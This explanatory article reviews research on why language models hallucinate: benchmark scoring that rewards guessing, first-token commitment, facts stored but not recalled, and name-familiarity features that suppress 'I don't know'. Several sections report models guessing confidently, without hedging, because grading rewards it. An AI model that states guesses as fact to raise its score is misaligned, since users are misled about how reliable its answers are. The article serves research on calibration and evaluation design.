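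*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to benchmarks in which one language model grades another. It argues that graders that favour long, confident replies encourage detailed fabrication. Kalai and colleagues raise the related concern that AI graders sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

### Two OpenAI models, with and without permission to guess

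In 2025, OpenAI compared a newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with an older one, o4-mini, to illustrate the scoring argument. The comparison used results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just a twentieth of a point per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. But OpenAI released the newer model anyway, so a developer will evidently accept a slightly lower accuracy score.

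For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, then added an instruction to make a best guess if unsure. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time, which shows that GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly.

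The researchers call a question that states how it will be marked an "open rubric". They also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on such questions with deductions for errors. With a deduction of 1 per error, telling the models the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But with deductions of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by declining every question. If guessing were simply a sensible response to the marking, stating the penalty clearly should have stopped it. The models adjusted too little, either because they overestimated their chances of being right or because a habit of guessing from training persisted despite the instruction.

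The same experiment tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. Without a stated rule, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with a deduction of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

### Benchmarks that deduct for errors

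Some benchmarks now use the kind of scoring that critics of plain accuracy wanted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and cites the incentive argument as a reason for the test's design. A right answer adds a point, an error deducts one, and an abstention or a partly correct answer counts as zero. The total runs from −100 to 100. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also added it to its general ranking of models in place of tests such as MMLU-Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

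Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Scores have since risen substantially. The table shows some results from the paper and from later rankings. The figures for wrong answers, and some others, are approximate and calculated from the published scores.

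| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Share of missed questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1 of the test) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The September figures are from the *AA-Omniscience* ranking, which GPT-6 Astra led with 44. The last row is from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score. The new version omits questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly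 comparable with the earlier ones.

Most of the improvement comes from knowing more. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the net score rose by about 38 points, 31 of them from additional right answers. When Fable 5.1 didn't have the right answer, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the same pattern in an earlier leader, which scored 13 mainly through its accuracy. With a one-point deduction for wrong answers, guessing is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that knows more can raise its score without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

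Other models do abstain. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right. A model can also reach a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate needs to be read together with accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%. Still, the large differences between models suggest that confident guessing depends on how developers train their models.

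### Abstaining is different from hedging

The incentive view explains quite well why a model answers when it could decline. It also explains why the answer is specific. If a question asks for a date, "sometime in autumn" scores zero under right-or-wrong marking, while "September 30" might score 1. This marking therefore favors a specific answer, however weak the evidence for it.

This view explains the wording less well. Suppose a grader checks only whether the reply names the right city. "Lyon" and "Lyon, I think" then have the same expected score, with or without a deduction for errors, so the grading gives the model no reason to include or omit the hedge. Something else has to account for the flat wording. A reward model may score confident answers higher, or the model may pick up the wording from its pretraining text. An encyclopaedia writer who doesn't know where a painter came from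 will usually leave the town out instead of writing "possibly Lyon". A base model could learn flat wording from such text before any of its answers were graded.

Deducting points for errors would not bring the hedges back either. With a threshold of 75%, a model should answer at both 76% and 99% confidence, and the rule gives it no reason to word the two answers differently. At 45% it should say "I don't know", which leaves out that the painter almost certainly came from one of two cities. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories of right, wrong and abstaining "deliberately simple", and say it would be desirable for evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess". They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. To score hedging phrases, graders would have to decide how much confidence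 each one conveys, which the speakers in the study by Terranova and colleagues could do only roughly.

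## The view that the choice of the first word hides a close contest

Another explanation for the missing hedges is that a model writes its reply one token at a time. Once a reply begins with "Mos", the model can no longer give an answer that starts differently, however probable that answer was one step earlier. Yeom and colleagues argue that for many wrong answers, the correct answer had a substantial probability at the commitment step, but a token from a wrong answer had a higher one, and the finished reply shows no sign of this. They report this for 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned models, with the highest shares in the largest models.

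That range needs careful handling, because most of those wrong answers begin with the same token as the right one.

### Adding up the wordings of one answer

The researchers measure the contest by the correct answer's summed probability at the commitment step:

summed probability = sum of P(token | question and text so far), over all tokens that begin an accepted surface form of the answer

Their datasets typically list 5 to 20 accepted names for each question. The researchers vary the capitalization and spacing of each name and take the first token of every version, which usually gives them 12 to 20 tokens. They prompt for short answers, so they treat the first token of the reply as the commitment step.

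In one example the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens of its accepted names have a total probability of 0.501, mostly split among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131, for another accepted name) and "St" (0.115). The most probable single token is "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it outputs "Mos", although the correct answer is 1.6 times as probable overall.

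At temperature 1, a sampled answer would begin with an accepted name about half the time and with "Mos" less than a third of the time. At temperature 0.5, "Mos" becomes slightly more likely than all the accepted beginnings together.

Yeom and colleagues gave each model 3,000 short questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA (trivia) and NQ-Open (real Google searches). They call an error a "commitment failure" if the summed probability of the correct answer was at least 0.2.

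| Instruction-tuned model | Commitment failures, as a share of all errors | Those that also began with a wrong token, as a share of all errors | Average probability of that wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26% | 5.7% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 6.0% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
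| Llama-3.2 3B | 28% | 7.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

The larger models made fewer errors overall, but their commitment failures rose in both number and share. In the Qwen models, the number rose from 453 to 777. A threshold of 0.4 lowers the shares to between 6.5% and 37.4%, but they still rise with model size.

### Most of these errors start like the right answer

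In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token also begins the correct answer, as when a model answers "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". If "Adam" had a probability of 0.9, the measure would count all of it toward Adam Smith, even though all of it may have belonged to Adam Levine. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish these cases. In the cathedral example, part of the 0.501 for "Saint" may likewise belong to other buildings, such as Saint Isaac's Cathedral in Saint Petersburg.

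The strict cases, which make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all errors, are those in which the model's first token, such as "Mos" when the answer is Saint Petersburg, begins no accepted name. These are much better evidence of a contest, since tokens that fit the right answer had at least a fifth of the probability and the model still produced a token that did not fit.

Some of the other 80% may be close contests too. A model that has written "Adam" can still give both "Smith" and "Levine" a substantial probability, in which case it commits to an answer only at the second token. The researchers measured the entropy at that token. When the token differed from the correct answer, as "Levine" does, the average entropy was 0.43 in the largest Qwen model and 0.59 in the largest Llama model, both lower than for an even choice between two tokens. In the base versions of the same models, the average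 was above 2. So the large instruction-tuned models tended to have a clear favourite among the surnames.

Some of the commitment failures may also be grading errors. The researchers marked replies by matching them against a list of accepted names, and Llama-3.1 70B got 44.7% of the questions right. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping group, used a language model as the judge, and Llama-3.1 70B scored 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. The prompts also differed, but a gap this large suggests that many of the earlier "errors" were right answers worded in ways the list didn't include. Such answers would often begin with an accepted token and so count as commitment failures.

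The later results support this suspicion. In the first study, the wrong answer began with an accepted token in 12% to 37% of all errors, depending on the model. In the second, the model's first token matched the correct one in about 7% of errors, averaged over 16 models. That study counted only the main name for each answer, which would explain part of the difference. The 47% figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

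### Large models rarely lose to a split

Grouping tokens by meaning before choosing one, the easy fix that the cathedral example suggests, would hardly help the largest instruction-tuned models, because nearly all of the correct answer's probability already falls on a single token. Grouping the 50 most probable tokens this way would have fixed only 1.8% of the strict cases in the 72B Qwen model and 2.4% in the 70B Llama model. In the base versions, it would have fixed a little more, 6.7% and 5.7%.

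Yeom and colleagues nevertheless say that the splitting of probability over surface forms is what distinguishes these errors from correct answers. Their main evidence comes from the 9B Qwen model. In the strict cases, the best single token for the correct answer had an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.78 when the model answered correctly. But the totals over all surface forms, given in an appendix, were almost the same as these single-token figures, at about 0.26 and 0.79. The correct answer lost mainly because its total probability was lower, not because that probability was split over several surface forms.

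The strict cases in large models are also less close than "close contest" suggests. In the median case, the wrong token had 1.65 times the correct answer's total probability in the 72B Qwen model and 1.45 times in the 70B Llama model. For Qwen, that is roughly 57% to 35%, a wider lead than Lyon's 45% to 40% in the painter example. Still, a user would want to know about an alternative with a 35% probability, but the reply does not mention it.

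Instruction tuning seems to widen the lead. In the strict cases, the wrong token's probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models, but only from 0.27 to 0.31 between the smallest and largest Qwen base models. The rise was similarly small in the Llama base models, from 0.26 to 0.33. This fits the loss of calibration that other researchers found after post-training. "Instruct" models have usually had other post-training too, so the comparison can't show which stage is responsible.

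Instruction tuning has much less effect on the number of contests. At the largest size, commitment failures made up 42% of errors in the Qwen base model and 41% in its instruction-tuned version. For Llama, the shares were 40% and 47%. In the Llama base models, the share rose with size, from 18% to 40%. A larger model plausibly has at least a weak association with more of the right answers, so more of its remaining errors have the right answer among the candidates. Instruction tuning then makes the wrong choice look more decisive.

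### Supplying the first token

A more direct test is to give the model the correct first token and see whether it can finish the answer. Sok and colleagues call this First-Token Cueing, after the way people can often recall a word on the tip of their tongue when they hear its first sound. If the answer is Saint Petersburg, they would start the model's reply with "Saint" and let the model continue.

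The tests covered 16 instruction-tuned models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English question sets. The main results include only answers of at least two tokens, because a one-token cue would give away a one-token answer. The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors, and more than 40% in 13 of the 16 models. It also made some correct answers wrong, but every model got more answers right overall. Size made little difference except among the weakest models. For example, the cue corrected 44.2% of errors in the 1B Llama model and 46.7% in the 70B one.

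Only the correct token had this effect. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. In one of these models, a neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") barely changed accuracy.

The researchers also checked how highly each model had ranked the correct first token before they supplied it. The table shows the results averaged over the 16 models.

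| Rank of the correct first token | Share of errors | Share of these that the cue corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2nd to 5th | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6th to 50th | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51st to 1,000th | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000th | 13.6% | 30.3% |

This limits how much the close-contest view can explain. In about 71% of errors, the first token of the correct answer's main name ranked sixth or lower. Its probability was therefore at most one sixth, since five other tokens were at least as probable, and it was not close to being the top choice. The cue still corrected many of these errors, so a model can often complete an answer even when its first token was far from being the top choice. These recall failures involve no near tie, and some errors may have no visible rival at all.

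### Does the cue give the answer away?

A first token also gives the model a hint. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place may guess Paris on learning that the city begins with "P". A model could correct its answer the same way, by guessing well rather than recalling the fact.

To test this, Sok and colleagues ran what they call a crossed-cue control. They used only questions for which the correct first token lay outside the model's own candidates, meaning the smallest set of tokens that together had 95% of the probability. The procedure was as follows:

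1. Pair two questions from the same dataset that ask for the same type of answer, such as a place or a person.
2. Give each question its own correct first token, and then the correct first token of the other question. Each token is therefore right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out any peculiarity of the token itself.
3. Compare only questions for which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7.
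4. Measure the average entropy of the text that the model writes after each token.

The four models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60.0% (Gemma 3 12B) to 66.7% (Llama-3.1 8B) of questions, where chance would give 50%. If the cue were only a hint, a model asked about the 1900 Olympics should continue "P" and "L" equally confidently. However, the wrong cue made the models drop their original answer about as often as the right one did.

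This only partly answers the objection. If a model always favoured the correct start when it had stored the fact, and otherwise favoured either start at random, a preference of 60% to 67% would mean that it had stored the fact in only 20% to 33% of these questions. The real pattern is surely less simple, but guessing could still account for many of the corrections. These questions were also the least favourable for recall, because the model had given the correct start so little probability.

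The researchers also had two Llama models attempt each question 16 times without a cue, writing out their reasoning before each answer. For the 8B model, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The cue and the reasoning therefore tend to fix the same errors, as one would expect if the models had stored those facts.

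None of this lets a model repair its own errors, because somebody has to know the correct token. The researchers tried to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers without that knowledge by starting a reply with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits and keeping the reply with the highest total probability. A correct answer was among the 36 replies for 64.2% of questions, but this method raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%.

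Among questions where the model's own first character was wrong, the correct character led to a more confident continuation than the median alternative 83% of the time, but a more confident one than the model's own choice only 40% of the time. The model was therefore usually more confident continuing its own wrong answer than it would have been continuing the right one.

### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

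These experiments used open models of modest size by current standards. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a wrong answer from a commercial model means that the model lacks the fact ("empty shelves") or has stored it but fails to retrieve it ("lost keys"). Answering this related question did not require the models' token probabilities.

They built a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models. To find out whether a model had encoded a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. One passage described the Scottish band Love and Money and stopped just before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. A fact counted as encoded if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the model's gradable replies to either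 task were correct.

To count as known, a fact had to pass a harder test. Without a passage, the model had to answer four questions, again getting more than half of the gradable replies to each one right. Two questions asked, in different words, who the band's bassist was, and the other two asked which band the bassist had helped to form.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
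|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, leading models of late 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking, which here means writing text before the answer. Recall failed most often for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

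The two definitions make the gap look larger than it would be for a user. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the passage and 74% when they reversed it. A passage of about 100 words also narrows the possible answers, much as a first token does, although the researchers tried to remove facts that a model could guess from the context.

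Even so, the results make it hard to blame most errors of leading models on facts they never learned, at least for material from Wikipedia. When the reverse questions came with four options, the models answered them about as well as the direct questions, or better, so they could recognize answers that they did not produce unaided.

### What thinking changes

In models trained to think, thinking made 40% to 65% of the encoded but unrecalled facts known, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer from this that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. The questions did not need several steps of deduction, and the models became more consistent when they thought, which would not happen if thinking merely produced more varied guesses. Training seems to matter, though, because asking the Gemma 3 models to reason step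 by step made some right answers easier to reach but made the larger models less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reasons by editing the thinking text of Gemini-2.5-Flash. They first replaced it with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler ones built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to be useful in itself. On the harder set, however, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

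The content of the thinking mattered more. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had written down, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and put the list before the question with thinking switched off. The list alone recovered most of the gain. This makes sense if related facts raise the score of the right answer, as the painter's name raises the scores of Lyon and Marseille. However, the model may invent the facts it writes down, and thinking that contained false facts led to wrong answers substantially more often.

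*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It found that the models do not reason in the way that best helps recall unless prompted, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall better.

In the painter example, thinking would delay the commitment step. The model could write about her teachers and exhibitions before it named a city, and those facts might help it choose between Lyon and Marseille. Gekhman and colleagues note that the thinking text often lists candidate answers, so it may show a contest that a direct reply hides.

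### Why the rest of the answer looks certain

The tokens that follow "Mos" can be nearly certain, as with the text after "Lyon". Suppose that in the cathedral example, "Moscow" accounts for 0.309 of the 0.312 probability of "Mos", and other names such as "Mostar" account for 0.003. The probability that "cow" comes next is then 0.309 ÷ 0.312, or about 99%. The 0.501 for the cathedral does not affect this result, because none of its accepted names begins with "Mos".

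The whole word still has a probability of only 0.309. Yeom and colleagues prove a general version of this jump to near-certainty for an idealised model in which different answers never share a first token. In that model, once the first token is chosen, all the probability moves to the answer it begins, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Real models show the same pattern. In Llama-3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues found that entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply after it. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than the entropy of the second or third token. Across all 16 models, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.83. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) likewise found that the first token of a false passage is easier to detect than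 later ones.

*The First Token Knows* (2026) turns this into a confidence score. It skips any spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most probable tokens at the first real word of the answer, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

confidence = 1 − entropy ÷ log(100)

A score of 1 means that one token has all the probability, and 0 means that all 100 are equally likely. In the painter example, Lyon has 45%, Marseille has 40% and a dozen other towns share the rest, which gives a score of about 0.70. If Lyon had 99%, the score would be about 0.98. The full stop after "Lyon" might score 0.98 in both cases, so a measurement taken one token later would not show the difference.

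For longer replies, Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from the 9B Qwen model. The tokens it chose had an average probability of about 0.85 to 0.95 throughout, in right and wrong answers alike, with only a small dip at the commitment step. (The study is less clear about whether the right answer was in contention in these sentences. Its main text gives the right answer an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step of wrong replies, while an appendix puts the figure near zero.)

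A reader sees only the words, which fit together as well after a guess as after a fact. The model may follow "She came from Lyon" with an accurate remark about the city's silk trade. That remark is evidence that the model has stored facts about Lyon, but a reader can easily take it as evidence that the painter came from there. The guess also becomes part of the text the model continues from. A later sentence about her training may then name an art school in Lyon, and the two statements will seem to confirm each other, although both rest on the same 45% guess.

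However, the model can still express doubt after choosing the first token. When it produces the token after "Lyon", its attention heads can read much of what earlier layers computed at the previous step, including support for Marseille. The recall experiments provide little evidence about why models so rarely hedge, because Sok and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues both instructed the models to give only the answer.

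## The view that recognising a name is mistaken for knowing the answer

Assistants sometimes decline to answer factual questions, and in at least one commercial model this depends largely on whether the name in the question is familiar. This suggests another explanation for confident errors: a familiar name suppresses "I don't know" even when the model can't recall the fact the user wants.

### Declining is the default

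The evidence comes from a March 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a substitute for the model that was easier to interpret and used it to chart which features influence which others. They then tested the chart by turning features up or down in the original model.

When asked in the chat format about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, the model declined to answer because its "can't answer" features outweighed the pathway for naming a sport. Surprisingly, features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activated the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to switch on by default whenever a name appears, strengthened them further.

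The model answers only when a familiar name overrides this default. When the researchers asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activated others that they labelled "known answer" and "known entity". These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher known for work on deep learning, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper by other people. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active again, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team who is less famous than Karpathy, none of the "known answer" features were active, and the model declined to answer.

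The table lists what happened when the researchers changed these features.

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "known answer" and "known entity" up | The model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan | "known answer" down | It sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "unknown name" up | It still did not decline |
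| Josh Batson | "known answer" up | It made up an answer, and the effect grew with the strength of the change |
| Andrej Karpathy | "known answer" and "known entity" down | It eventually declined |

In the third row, turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline, though it should have if the circuit were complete. The changes that did work had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy result shows that the "known" features helped to keep the model from declining, but it doesn't show whether the model was almost as likely to name one of Karpathy's real papers.

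### The earlier finding in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found signs of a similar mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

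They then looked for a difference in the model's representation of the last token of each name. For this they used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into a few directions from a large dictionary, many of them with a recognisable meaning. They scored each direction by how selectively it responded to known names:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

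Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. To find directions that worked for names in general, the researchers kept those whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. The "known" direction responded to the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" direction to the invented "20 Angry Men". A misspelling, "Michael Joordan", also activated the "unknown" direction.

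To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to its representations raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's parameters cut refusals sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. As in the Anthropic study, the changes to the representations were large, about twice the size of the representations themselves.

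The researchers found these directions in the base model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. Apparently, pretraining produced the recognition signal and post-training taught the model to use it in deciding when to refuse. Adding the "unknown" direction also made the attention heads that fetch attributes attend less to the name, and adding the "known" direction made them attend more. So when a name is familiar, the model is less likely to decline to answer and draws more on what it associates with that name.

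### Later work on the gate

The strongest steering result so far comes from Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked it about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The familiarity direction was the average representation of the famous group minus the average of the other two. Steering the model away from familiarity raised its refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity cut refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Steering along random directions of the same size only garbled the text and never produced a refusal.

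Brzezinka also found a second direction, much later in the network, that distinguished refusals from answers. Pushing the model away from it roughly halved refusals about the obscure and invented athletes, but pushing towards it did not make the model refuse questions about the famous ones. This suggests that recognising a name and deciding to decline are separate steps. But the experiment changed the model's state at every token it generated, so it doesn't prove that the familiarity signal normally drives refusals.

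Some models have no working mechanism for declining questions about unfamiliar names. In the same study, the largest models tested from three other families (Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3) never declined in 1,600 answers each, although a simple classifier could detect familiarity from their internal states. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for real cities. It seems to have a particular tendency to decline biographical questions, which familiarity alone wouldn't produce.

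The kind of fact matters too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions about made-up names, 200 for each of 15 relations. If the gate depended only on the name, the models should have declined about equally often for every relation. Instead, they invented answers more often for relations that a simple formula describes well:

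representation of the answer ≈ W × representation of the name + b

The formula uses the same W and b for every name. It works well for the country of a landmark and less well for the head of a company. The correlation between how well it worked and how often the models made up an answer ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across models. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula lets a model produce a plausible answer for any name, even one it has nothing stored about. For example, one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. For real names, wrong answers were more often of the right kind when the formula worked well. These are only correlations, and relations also differ in other ways, such as how many plausible answers they have.

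### Familiar names with unreliable facts

Answering whenever a name is familiar would do little harm if models reliably knew the facts about the people they recognise. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same people. The study tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family, on the same three groups of athletes. The prompt asked for one sentence saying who each person was.

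Brzezinka trained a classifier to distinguish famous from invented names using each model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Each model then answered every question five times. The table counts the famous athletes for whom all five answers were correct, first under a strict grader and then under one that allowed harmless omissions and cut-off sentences.

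| Bielik model | AUROC, famous or invented name | All correct, strict (of 42) | All correct, lenient (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model distinguished the names almost perfectly, yet it was never fully correct about a famous athlete under the strict grader. Typically, a small model identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict counts exaggerate the problem because they include some answers that the length limit cut off, but the lenient counts show the same pattern.

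Among the famous athletes, Brzezinka found no signal in the internal state that reliably separated those a model got right from those it got wrong. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model, but that model got only nine athletes wrong, and results for the other models were inconsistent. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 0.78 to 0.87 on the three larger models. These scores are not directly comparable with the classifier's, because the semantic entropy test also included the obscure and invented athletes, and errors about those are easier to spot.

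Across all 2,520 answers about athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. The request for a single sentence may have made declining and hedging less likely, but it can't be the whole reason, because Gemma-4-12B was given the same prompts and declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. So when training encourages it, a model of similar size can answer or decline according to how familiar a name is.

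Under the strict grader, Gemma was fully correct about only 7 of the 42 famous athletes. For at least 28 of them, it answered at least once but did not answer correctly every time. We would expect this if recognising a name leads the model to answer whether or not the facts it recalls are sound.

Familiarity is still a useful guide across a wider range of names. Brzezinka's follow-up sorted real people and places by how often readers viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages. Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% for the least-viewed tenth to 68% for the most-viewed, and familiarity predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.76. Familiarity is a reasonable sign of whether a model knows much about someone, but a poor sign of whether one particular fact about a well-known person is right.

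### Recognising the wrong person

A gate based on name recognition could also open for a name that only resembles a famous one. The results for altered spellings of famous names in *When the Text Is Silent* seem to confirm this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched 66% of the altered names to the famous person, GPT-5.6 Luna 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95%.

These figures are weaker evidence of mistaken identity than they seem. The prompt instructed the models to give a familiar person's name if an unfamiliar name closely resembled it, so a model that followed this instruction had detected the resemblance and reported it. When the same altered names appeared in short texts that gave no personal details, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's details about 1% of the time, and the other two models never did.

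The study's results for wholly invented names are more worrying. Despite an instruction not to guess, Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to know a specific real person for 5% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna for 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20%. Some of these names may belong to real people, since the researchers excluded only the names of notable people. But the models evidently recognise some names wrongly, in addition to making errors about people they recognise correctly.

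### Why a name cannot reveal a close contest

Suppose a model answers questions about a painter whenever the painter's name is familiar enough. Asked where a well-known painter came from, it will write "Lyon" whether it gives Lyon a probability of 99% or gives Lyon 45% and Marseille 40%, because the name is equally familiar in both cases. People can make a similar error when a familiar question makes them feel that they know the answer.

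The order in which the model processes a prompt supports this argument. Ferrando and colleagues could detect whether the model recognised a name at the name's last token, in the middle layers. When the name comes first, as in the Beats Music prompt, the model processes it before the words that specify which fact the user wants, so the recognition signal there can't reflect a comparison between two cities. If the question mentions the city first, the signal could take that into account. The request for a paper "written by Andrej Karpathy" also put what the user wanted before the name, and the "known" features were weaker there than for Michael Jordan, though Karpathy may simply be a less familiar name.

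*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which it strongly associates with Obama, instead of "Honolulu". They collected answers to about 12,300 such prompts from each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To see which errors came from associations with the name, they stopped the model from attending to the name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

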